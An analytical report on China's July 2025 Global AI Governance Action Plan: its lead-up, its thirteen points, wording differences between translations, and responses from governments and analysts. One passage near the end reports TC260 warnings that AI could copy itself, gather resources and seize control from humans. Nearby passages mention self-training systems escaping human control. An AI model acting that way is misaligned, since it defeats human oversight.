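# China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

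## China's proposals before the plan, 2023 to 2024

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) is a thirteen-point document on how countries should cooperate in building, using and regulating artificial intelligence. It came out on 26 July 2025 at a large annual conference in Shanghai, where China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The official English version, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), describes AI as an "international public good", something all countries can benefit from. Its thirteen points range from power supply and data to safety and the role of the United Nations.

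China led up to the Action Plan with four texts on AI governance, which it put forward between October 2023 and September 2024. One of them became a UN resolution. In the same period, UN members negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a general agreement on digital policy that the Action Plan aims to help carry out.

### The Shanghai conference

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. Much of it is a trade fair. For 2024, the organisers expected more than 500 companies and 1,500 exhibits, along with prizes, contests and hundreds of forums, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024). But its hosts are public bodies. That year there were nine: the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and technology, and industry and information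 technology; the state planning agency; the internet regulator; the Shanghai city government; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and the national association for science and technology.

In 2024 the organisers lengthened the event's English name to "World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". Shortly before the opening, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning explained the new emphasis, saying that governing AI had become a major task for all countries and that China wanted the conference to serve as a platform for cooperation on it, according to Xinhua's *Li to attend World AI Conference, global AI governance meetings* (2024). The longer name reflected a diplomatic meeting attached to the fair. Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, gave the opening speech. Nobody of that rank had attended before, according to *Special Edition*, a conference recap by the Beijing-based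 AI safety organisation Concordia AI. China also convened ministers from more than thirty countries for a roundtable, which discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative) on 18 October 2023, in a speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum. The forum brings together countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, most of them developing ones. On the same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), linked the 2023 Initiative to Xi's earlier initiatives on development, security and civilisation.

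The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) sets out its proposals in eleven short paragraphs. Early on, it addresses sovereignty, stating that anyone who supplies AI products or services abroad should obey the receiving country's laws and that China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". A later paragraph states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The mention of social systems extends this claim beyond poor countries to one-party states, including China.

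China's objection to technological barriers followed from that equality. China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. It did not say who was responsible, but US export controls on advanced chips were the obvious target. China also supported talks within the UN framework about an international body to govern AI, but did not specify what powers the body would have.

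The 2023 Initiative also covers safety. It proposes testing by level of risk, permanent human control, and systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It contains nothing a reader could later check, because it sets no budget or deadline and names no responsible agency.

Two weeks after Xi's speech, on 1 and 2 November, the United Kingdom held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China was one of 28 countries that signed the resulting declaration along with the European Union, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The signatories backed an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. China attended this meeting about the dangers of advanced systems with its own published position, which gave as much space to access as to danger. Beijing may have chosen the date of its release with Bletchley in mind, but that is a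 guess, since the Belt and Road Forum had its own calendar. It did want a wider audience quickly, and on 23 October its ambassador forwarded the text to the UN Secretary-General (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

China was less accommodating at the next summit in the series, in Seoul in May 2024, where it refused to sign the agreements. In *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South*, a memo for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, Dohmen (2024) contrasts this refusal with China's energetic work at the UN and among developing countries.

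### A resolution and a declaration, July 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with 123 co-sponsors, including China. The Assembly adopted China's own resolution, number 78/311, on 1 July. Both passed by consensus and neither is binding, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. No source gives an exact count of co-sponsors for the Chinese resolution, but ABC News and China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) both give "over 140". Razdan reports in the *South China Morning Post* that the United States was one of them.

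The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) deals with help in training, equipment, data and institutions that lets a country build, use and regulate AI itself. The Assembly notes with concern that the AI divide between and within countries is widening. It encourages developed countries, and developing ones "in a position to do so", to offer training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technology transfer. The transfer is to be "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government is obliged to provide technology. The resolution does not cover military AI. The Assembly also asks the Secretary-General to report, without new funding, on the difficulties of developing countries.

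One paragraph of the resolution, which the United States co-sponsored, calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the whole life cycle of AI systems. Ten days before the General Assembly adopted the resolution, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Speaking to reporters, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations. He also used the paragraph's language to criticize the Treasury rule, which he said amounted to sanctions and did not foster an inclusive business environment.

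The resolution also refers repeatedly to human rights, a phrase that does not appear in the 2023 Initiative or in the declaration issued in Shanghai three days after the resolution. Including this language was presumably one of the concessions needed to reach consensus.

That second July text is the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it at the opening of WAIC on 4 July, according to Concordia AI, whose staff were present. Sources differ on whose statement it is. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) that the conference issued it, and China Daily wrote that the event "adopted" it. *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), published on a Shanghai news site, called it China's stance. The version published by the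 Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is full of phrases such as "we agree" and "we decide", but it has no list of signatories and closes by looking forward to "positive responses from governments". There is no sign that any state signed it, so it is best read as a Chinese position in the form of a conference statement.

It has five headings:

1. Promoting AI development: research and industrial use, fair distribution of infrastructure, lawful data flows, training, and each country's right to make its own AI laws.
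2. Maintaining AI safety: data protection, testing by level of risk, human supervision, cybersecurity, and joint action against disinformation and criminal or terrorist use.
3. Developing the AI governance system: a global mechanism with the UN as the main channel, a stronger voice for developing countries, and exchange of practice in testing and certification.
4. Strengthening public participation and improving literacy: consultation and surveys on decisions about AI, and public education about the technology and its risks.
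5. Improving quality of life and increasing social well-being: AI for environmental protection, energy management, healthcare, schooling and care of the elderly.

Chinese commentators treated the Shanghai Declaration as a way of putting the 2023 Initiative into effect. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, Cai (2024), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, praises China for not restricting cooperation to members of a group. This openness also left the declaration without binding force. Cai acknowledges that China had long lagged in building international mechanisms and lacked platforms for carrying out its proposals. In his speech at the conference where the declaration was issued, Li Qiang called for an "international mechanism with universal participation", a year before he proposed WAICO.

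### The Compact and China's offer, September 2024

The *Global Digital Compact* is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted at a summit in New York in September 2024. AI governance is one of its five objectives. The others are closing digital divides, widening access to the digital economy, protecting human rights online, and governing data. Under the human rights objective, governments commit to refrain from internet shutdowns.

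The AI commitments, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, provided for the two UN mechanisms that China would later back in the Action Plan. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is to make evidence-based assessments of risks, opportunities and impacts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue) is to bring together governments and other interested parties on the margins of existing UN conferences. Member states left the details to further negotiation. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the General Assembly did not settle the terms of both until 26 August 2025, a month after the Action Plan appeared.

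Much of the rest of the AI objective concerns capacity building. Governments promise to support affordable computing power, representative data sets and access to open AI models in developing countries. They also ask the Secretary-General to develop voluntary funding options that take into account a proposed Global Fund on AI.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All on 25 September 2024, at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted at UN headquarters. High-level representatives of more than eighty countries and international organisations attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024). The ministry's *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) lists five goals (infrastructure, use in industry, skills, data, and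 safety) and ten actions.

The firmest of the ten is a promise to hold ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. No other item has a number and a date. The government also said it would run short and medium-term training programmes and share teaching materials. In most of the rest, China says that, with others, it "is ready to" develop AI infrastructure, joint laboratories, and language and data resources, set up an international platform for capacity building, cooperate on AI models for farming, health care and poverty reduction, and exchange methods for testing and regulating AI. China gave no budget, but outsiders could check whether it held the workshops, and the 2023 Initiative had contained no commitment that could be checked in this way.

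China was also making regional arrangements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* lists a China-BRICS AI centre that opened in Beijing in July 2024, for the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. Later that month, China and African governments agreed a digital cooperation plan that also provides for an AI cooperation centre.

### Why capacity building came to the centre

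China explained its proposals by pointing to unequal access to AI. Introducing resolution 78/311, Fu Cong said that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it (China Daily, *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits*, 2024). He told reporters that China had acted because the gap between the developed North and the developing South was growing, and because the UN, as the most representative forum, should have the central role. Wang Yi was more combative in September, saying that AI should not become a tool for maintaining hegemony.

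The premise that the AI divide is widening is sound. The Compact puts the number of people without an internet connection at 2.6 billion, and the General Assembly accepted the premise without a vote. Outside analysts instead question China's motive and what it leaves out.

Drawing on a closed workshop of experts and policymakers in July 2024, Dohmen argues that China has steered international discussion towards capacity building and away from ethical standards. Participants described a Chinese argument that Western-style regulation holds poor countries back by raising costs and creating barriers to entry. In *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that China's strategy has two parts. Exports and training extend its material power, while diplomacy at the UN makes its state-centred approach to AI look legitimate to the Global South, the developing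 countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever a customer runs it.

China also has a commercial interest in the Global South. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* puts these countries at 85 percent of the world's population and 40 percent of its output. Chinese firms already had a foothold there through the Digital Silk Road, the digital arm of the Belt and Road programme. According to DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), the Digital Silk Road turned from cables and telecom networks towards AI diplomacy, standards and training in 2023, the year of Xi's initiative.

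Dohmen's charge of neglecting governance is only partly right. Safety is one of the five goals of the September 2024 offer, which includes joint risk assessment and exchanges on testing. The charge is stronger on human rights, which get little attention in the texts that China wrote alone.

The connection with US chip controls is better supported, because much of the evidence comes from Chinese officials: the attack on "unilateral coercive measures" in 2023, Li Qiang's appeal at WAIC for free trade in equipment, and Fu Cong's complaint about the Treasury rule on the day his resolution passed. In defending every country's equal right to AI technology, China was also defending its own right to buy American chips. The controls also shaped what China could offer. MP-IDSA's *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from an Indian defence institute, describes a country short of high-end chips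 that concentrates on efficiency, open-source models and large-scale deployment. China could share downloadable models, seminars and practical applications without having the best hardware.

In May 2026, Basu found that developing countries were using Chinese AI products and attending the seminars without endorsing Beijing's vision or its proposed institutions. This was two months before the treaty founding WAICO.

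## What the thirteen points say, and what changed from 2024

Capacity building was the centre of China's proposals in 2024, but it is one of thirteen points in the Action Plan. The official English version, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is only about 1,500 words long, so most subjects get a few sentences.

Four days after the release, China's UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General. In *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, Fu (2025) described it as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Circulation does not make the text binding or mean that the Assembly endorses it. The UN copy lists both Chinese and English as original languages, so neither version is officially a translation, although the two do not always match.

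### The English and Chinese wording

The English and Chinese versions differ on the plan's central claim. The English version calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese text, which the news site Huanqiu carried in full as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), uses 也可以是, "can also be". The newsletter Sinocism translated the phrase as "can also serve as", and a translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also keeps the "can". The Chinese wording means that AI might become a public good if countries handle it well. That is easier to defend than the English claim, since a company can shut people out of its model by charging for it.

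The English translations also differ in how much China seems to promise. Most of the Chinese sentences have verbs such as "promote" and "build" but no subject, which is normal in official Chinese prose. English needs a subject, so the ministry's translation adds "we need to" where Sinocism's adds "we will". As a result, Sinocism's version reads like a list of pledges, while the ministry's reads like a list of tasks for everybody. The preamble calls on "all parties" to act, which favours the ministry's reading.

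The same preamble lists six principles:

1. AI for good and in service of humanity
2. respect for national sovereignty
3. alignment with development goals
4. safety and controllability
5. fairness and inclusiveness
6. open cooperation

In Chinese, the third is just "development-oriented", which is broader than the English wording. The English could suggest agreed targets, such as the UN's.

The first three points promote the wide use of AI. Point 1 calls on governments, companies, researchers and citizens to speed up digital infrastructure and spread AI around the world. Point 2 encourages bold experiments, joint research platforms and the removal of technology barriers. Point 3 promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, farming, driverless cars and other areas, and encourages countries to share infrastructure and experience.

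### Infrastructure, open source and data

Under point 4, countries would speed up the construction of clean power, networks, computing capacity and data centres, and help the Global South to develop AI suited to local conditions. The Spanish version of the document that Fu submitted is stricter than the Chinese and English originals, because it calls for data centres and other infrastructure that run on clean energy. The originals list clean power as a separate item to build, so a data centre that ran on coal would not contradict them.

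Point 4 also mentions a "unified computing power standard system" without explaining it. Chips from different makers run different types of calculation at different speeds, and often need different software. This makes it hard to compare the capacity of two data centres or move work between them. A common standard could settle the units of measurement, the technical connections, or both. Whoever wrote the standard would have some influence over which chips could easily meet it.

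Point 7 deals with AI's own use of resources. Data centres need electricity for their chips and often water for cooling, and the plan proposes joint efficiency standards for both, along with low-power chips and more efficient algorithms. *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025), by a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits the plan with pioneering the idea of "sustainable AI". The idea is at least new to this series of Chinese texts. The 2023 Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration mention the environment only as something AI could help to protect. But an efficiency standard limits only the energy needed for a given amount of computing, so total consumption could keep rising.

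The plan covers open source in more detail than any other development subject. Open-source AI means models, code and documentation that developers publish for others to use and change. Point 5 calls for cross-border communities and secure platforms for sharing this material, partly so that countries don't pay twice for the same work. Developers would share technical documentation, including instructions for calling one program from another, and would make their products compatible. The point also calls for a compliance system and for safety guidelines that open-source communities would follow. It does not define the compliance system, which would presumably check at least that people who reuse a model follow its licence.

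Only "non-sensitive" technology is to flow openly, and the plan leaves each government to decide what is sensitive. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, suggests how China might decide. It requires companies that supply models and algorithms abroad to comply with export controls. China can therefore oppose American barriers under point 2 while keeping its own under point 5. The same framework lists open source under supply chain security, next to joint development of chips and software. Publishing models thus also helps protect China in case other countries cut off its access to their technology.

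Point 6 has a similar qualification. It supports the "lawful, orderly and free flow" of data, and "lawful" leaves each country's restrictions on exporting data in place. Within those restrictions, countries would create high-quality data sets together and "explore" a global platform for sharing them. They would also protect privacy and remove bias. The reference to the "diversity" of data and of human civilisation may mean that training data should cover more languages and cultures. Most of this was already in the Shanghai Declaration, though the global platform was not.

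### Standards and safety

Point 8 covers technical standards and names three bodies: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The English text supports their "role", while the Chinese is firmer and uses a verb that means "relying on" them. Both versions also stress industry's part in producing standards on security, industrial use and ethics. This favours countries with large technology firms, including China, because companies already supply many of the engineers who draft such standards.

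*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), notes that TC260 is the Chinese counterpart of an ISO and IEC committee. TC260 writes China's domestic AI safety standards, and its members therefore have a regular way to help write international ones.

Much of point 10, on safety, follows TC260's 2024 framework. Tiered management, traceability, data security, information sharing and emergency response all appear as headings in the framework, some in almost the same English words. The framework is more detailed than the Action Plan, so it is the best indication of what the plan's short phrases would require.

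Point 10 proposes timely risk assessment and a "widely recognized" safety framework, followed by "categorized and tiered management". Under this approach, a government would sort AI systems by type and use, grade each by the harm it could cause, and set stricter duties for the higher grades. A program that recommends films might need no special approval, while one that helps run a power grid might need tests before release, regular inspections and a way to switch it off. TC260's framework also requires registration of systems that pass a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, or that serve particular industries.

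In September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan, TC260 published a second version with five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". The grade depends on a system's setting, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an account by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, still found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". China was still working out the details of the approach it was recommending to other countries.

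Point 10 calls for a system of risk testing and evaluation, without which tiers are of little use. It also covers incident response, where the Chinese text is clearer than the English and refers to sharing "threat information" and building mechanisms for emergency response. In TC260's framework, this means developers and service providers report flaws and incidents, while authorities prepare emergency plans and hold drills. Doing this between countries would also require contact points and some agreement about what counts as an incident, and governments may be slow to tell a rival about a weakness that the rival could exploit.

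A traceability system would let an investigator trace an AI service or its output to its source. TC260 proposes digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public, plus visible and hidden labels on what they produce. If a fake video spread online, the labels could help show which service had made it and how it had spread. Companies would have to add the labels, websites would have to preserve them, and countries would have to use compatible formats. Sheehan and Singer report that China had put some standards for labelling AI-generated content into effect by October 2025. A system that traces content can also expose the person who made it, but the Action Plan contains no rule on who may look up the records.

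Point 10 also calls for more research spending and better interpretability, which is people's ability to understand how a model arrives at its output. It doesn't specify how much to spend or how interpretable a model must be before release.

The Action Plan uses weaker verbs than earlier Chinese texts. In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for countries to "carry out" tiered management, while the Action Plan calls for them to "explore" it, along with traceability. The weaker wording may be a courtesy to other governments, since respect for sovereignty is one of the six principles, but it also means that a country could comply by discussing these measures without adopting them.

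Under Point 9, public services such as health care, education and transport should lead in using reliable AI, with regular safety assessments and respect for privacy and intellectual property.

### The UN and capacity building

Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" for global digital governance and promises support for the two mechanisms in the Global Digital Compact, the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. The official English version gives the panel's full name, including the word "Independent", which the Chinese text omits. The omission may only be an abbreviation, because the Chinese phrase for the UN Dialogue is also short. The English version has equal standing at the UN.

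The Action Plan calls for both mechanisms to start work early and to hold "meaningful discussions". It does not propose giving them power to inspect AI systems or bind governments. The 2023 Initiative supported talks on an international institution to govern AI, but the Action Plan does not repeat this. It adds point 13, which encourages companies, think tanks and international forums to set up their own exchanges on AI policy and technology.

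In point 12, capacity building becomes a task for "leading countries in AI", a group that includes both China and the United States. The drafters encourage them to help developing countries in six ways:

- cooperation on AI infrastructure
- joint laboratories
- platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments
- education and training
- events that match suppliers of AI with customers
- joint data sets and collections of text

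As the matching events show, capacity building can also be export promotion. ANSI's summary of the support for developing countries includes "technology transfers", but the phrase does not appear in the plan's official English text. A joint laboratory may pass on know-how, while a supplier may sell a finished product without sharing any.

Mutual recognition is the most ambitious item. *Mutual recognition*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), explains that countries can keep their own rules while accepting test results or certificates from each other's testing and certification bodies. For telecoms equipment, governments already recognise each other's competent laboratories and accept their reports for regulatory purposes, under the agreements in *Mutual Recognition Agreements for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment*, a page from the American measurement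 institute (NIST).

For AI, this would mean that a model tested in Shanghai would not have to repeat the same tests in Nairobi. A country with few specialists would save money and time. But it would first need to agree with China on the tests, on which laboratories were competent, and on when a company had to repeat the tests after changing the model. It would also rely on the supplier's home country for evidence about the product. The tests are not yet dependable either. Sheehan and Singer describe the measurement of AI safety as a relatively immature field in China and elsewhere. Tests can show whether a router meets a radio standard, but there is no equally settled way to show that a general-purpose model is safe.

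### Changes from the Shanghai Declaration

The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 is the closest earlier text, since it came from the same conference. The differences below come from comparing the official English versions, from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office and the foreign ministry. The numbers refer to points in the Action Plan.

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
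|---|---|---|
| Open source | Absent | Communities, compliance and safety guidelines (5) |
| Computing standards | Absent | Unified system (4) |
| AI's use of energy and water | Absent | Efficiency standards (7) |
| Emergency response | Absent | Present (10) |
| Interpretability | Absent | Present (10) |
| International bodies | The UN as main channel | The UN, with the UN Panel and UN Dialogue (11); ITU, ISO and IEC (8) |
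| Employment | Monitor and reduce harm | Absent |
| Disinformation | Joint action | Absent |
| Terrorist use | Joint prevention | Absent |
| Human supervision | Present | Absent |
| Accountability | Mechanisms for regulation and accountability | Absent |
| Public consultation | Consultation and surveys | Absent |

Both texts include traceability and testing by risk level. Some of the additions are less new than they appear in the table. The 2023 Initiative included open source and explainability, but the declaration dropped both. Open source probably came back because Chinese developers were by then publishing so many models themselves. The declaration could hardly have named the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, because governments only adopted the Compact two months later.

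The losses from 2024 are harder to explain. The Action Plan has a general phrase about preventing "misuse and abuse", which could cover terrorism and disinformation, and lists "controllability" as a principle, but neither phrase assigns a decision to a human. Traceability doesn't replace accountability, because it can show which company made a harmful system, but someone still has to decide what that company owes the people it harmed. The public also has a smaller role than in 2024. Point 1 invites citizens to take part in developing AI and point 12 promises to improve their skills, but no point gives them a say in decisions.

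The Action Plan also omits two smaller points that matter to the countries China was courting. The declaration called for developing countries to have a stronger voice in AI governance, and for suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. Both ideas go back to the 2023 Initiative. The Action Plan mostly treats developing countries as recipients of help, and it replaces the call to obey local law with general respect for sovereignty.

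### What the text lacks

The Action Plan sets no deadlines of its own, gives no budget, and does not make any ministry, company or international body responsible for a particular task. In this respect it is vaguer than Wang Yi's September 2024 offer, which included ten workshops by the end of 2025. Point 11 comes closest to being checkable, because outsiders could see whether the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue start work.

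The plan has no signatories either. Liang describes it as a joint release by China and its international partners, but no partner appears in the text, and only Fu signed the letter to the UN. Like the Shanghai Declaration, the plan is a Chinese position published by a conference.

The plan sets no threshold of computing power or dangerous ability that would trigger extra tests for the most capable systems or stop their release. It does not mention military AI, though the 2023 Initiative had urged major powers to be prudent about it. It also does not mention loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it.

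Chinese specialists had already considered that danger. TC260 warned in 2024 that AI might one day copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. It also warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second version, in September 2025, discussed both dangers further and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Neither version is binding. Sheehan and Singer judge the second to be mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it during China's national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. The more serious warnings were therefore in guidance for Chinese regulators and developers, while the text for the rest of the world was mostly about development. The documents do not explain this difference. China may have thought that poorer countries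 cared more about access to AI than about its extreme risks, and it may also have wanted to avoid limits on its own developers.

The plan also doesn't mention WAICO, which Li Qiang proposed the same day. Point 13 supports "inclusive governance platforms" in general terms, and the only new international mechanisms the plan names belong to the UN.

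## How governments and analysts responded in 2025

### Li Qiang's speech and his audience

Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC on 26 July 2025 by warning that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources for AI, and that controls and restrictions would make it an "exclusive game" for them. He also acknowledged that a shortage of semiconductors was a major bottleneck, according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral. Deccan Herald's *China's Premier Li proposes global Artificial Intelligence cooperation organisation* (2025) notes that Li did not name the United States but mentioned the short supply of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent.

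Li also said that countries had to weigh AI development against security risks and urgently needed a consensus on this, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). He called for a global framework and rules to be formed soon, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, reports that he also argued for permanent human control of AI, which the Action Plan reduces to the word "controllability". The government published only a summary of the speech, which was much like the 2024 summary, but the full speech covered some of these subjects in more depth.

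More than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions attended the opening, including 12 winners of prizes such as the Nobel and the Turing Award, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). One of the winners was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about the dangers of AI. China also held a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. Concordia AI found that the meeting produced no immediate results and that the official account of it emphasised closing AI divides more than risk.

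Speakers elsewhere at the conference were more worried, and two of them raised dangers that the Action Plan does not mention. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state-affiliated think tank, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed China's top leaders on AI in April, said that systems that run their own training might escape human control.

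### America's AI Action Plan

Three days before the conference, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text. Unlike the Chinese plan, the US plan assigns tasks to named federal agencies, but both cover exports, open models, international bodies and safety testing.

America's AI Action Plan directs the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for exporting complete packages of chips, models, software and standards. Federal lenders and development agencies would then help arrange sales to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". Allies would also be expected to follow American export controls, and the plan suggests tariffs as one way to pressure those that do not. China's Action Plan calls on leading countries to help developing ones, partly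 through events that match suppliers with customers. It does not require countries to join an alliance, but no lender backs it.

Both governments favour open models. The American document leaves the decision to release a model to its developer, and proposes cheaper access to computing power for start-ups and universities. Its stated reason is that open models could become global standards, so the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values". The Chinese text presents open source as a way to share technology and avoid duplicated work. It adds safety guidelines, which the American section on open models lacks. Chinese developers would also gain influence if other countries built on their models, though the Chinese text does not mention this.

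The sharpest disagreement is about international bodies. China makes the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and supports the standards work of the ITU. America's AI Action Plan lists both among the bodies that have proposed AI rules or strategies, and says too many such efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies. It tells American officials to use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", and does not call for them to leave.

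The American document has a clearer plan for domestic safety testing and is more specific about the dangers. It directs a centre in the Commerce Department to work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons, but does not require companies to take part. The same centre is to examine Chinese models for censorship, hidden access points and other malicious behaviour. The Action Plan names no testing body, but it says more about international cooperation, proposing that countries recognise each other's safety assessments and share information about threats.

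An expert quoted by CNBC said that "two camps" were forming, with China preferring a multilateral approach and the United States building a bloc against it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025), which cites an unnamed Chinese expert who called the rivalry a contest of visions rather than technologies and said that open source was narrowing the technological gap. This is a weak answer to CNBC's expert, since countries can also divide into camps over visions.

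### Washington rejects global governance

Ten days after WAIC opened, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, presented the American offer to Asia-Pacific ministers in Asia. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told them they could follow Europe's "model of fear and overregulation" or make a deal with the United States. He offered loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance for AI exports. He did not name China or its plan, but he said that competitor nations were "still only following" American innovation. He also promised buyers "AI sovereignty". Respect for national sovereignty is one of the six principles of China's plan, so both governments were telling possible customers that they could remain independent while relying on foreign technology.

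Kratsios was blunter at a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September, saying that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He also dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as an ideological fixation. Axios (2025) noted that if AI caused a disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

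Washington's objection to "centralized control" does not apply to the Action Plan, which would give the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue no power over governments. Washington had more reason to object to Li's call for global rules, but Li had said that those rules would need broad consensus.

China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had spoken just before Kratsios. The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows that Ma listed the Action Plan among China's contributions to AI governance and condemned the cutting of supply chains. He also called for human control, accountability mechanisms and joint action against terrorist use of AI. China evidently still supported all three, which were in the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 but not in the Action Plan.

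### Other governments

In the same debate, the speakers for the United Kingdom, Denmark, Greece, Slovenia, Algeria, Somalia, Sierra Leone, Guyana, Panama and Pakistan did not mention the Action Plan. This is little evidence of whether they approved of it, because the debate was about peace and security, which the plan barely covers. But it suggests that the plan was not yet a common point of reference two months after its release.

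Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, talked about his country's AI Security Institute and an international scientific report on AI safety. Denmark supported a global framework for AI governance but emphasised human rights law and a role for civil society and companies.

Several developing countries described the problem much as China does. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. Pakistan's defence minister wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and opposed technological monopoly. He was the warmest of these speakers towards China, praising the Chinese-led resolution of 2024 as a blueprint for capacity building, although the whole General Assembly had adopted that resolution.

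The African speakers were also wary of outside suppliers in general. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and the Algerian minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted to limit the power of the few countries and companies that dominate AI, and China is one of those countries. African governments could therefore agree with Li's complaint about concentration without wanting to rely on Chinese technology.

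It is less clear what the EU's institutions, India and the governments of Southeast Asia thought of the text in 2025. Their later decisions on joining WAICO are a rough guide. Indonesia and Malaysia joined in July 2026 and India did not, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

Press coverage in the Global South can suggest more official support than it contains. Kenya's state broadcaster published Biegon's approving report, *Toward a Shared Future* (2025), which describes the plan as "adopted" with "extensive international participation" but quotes only one official, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry. The praise in Maldives Voice's *China launches global AI governance plan, calls for multilateral cooperation* comes from the Chinese ambassador.

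### The claim of broad consensus

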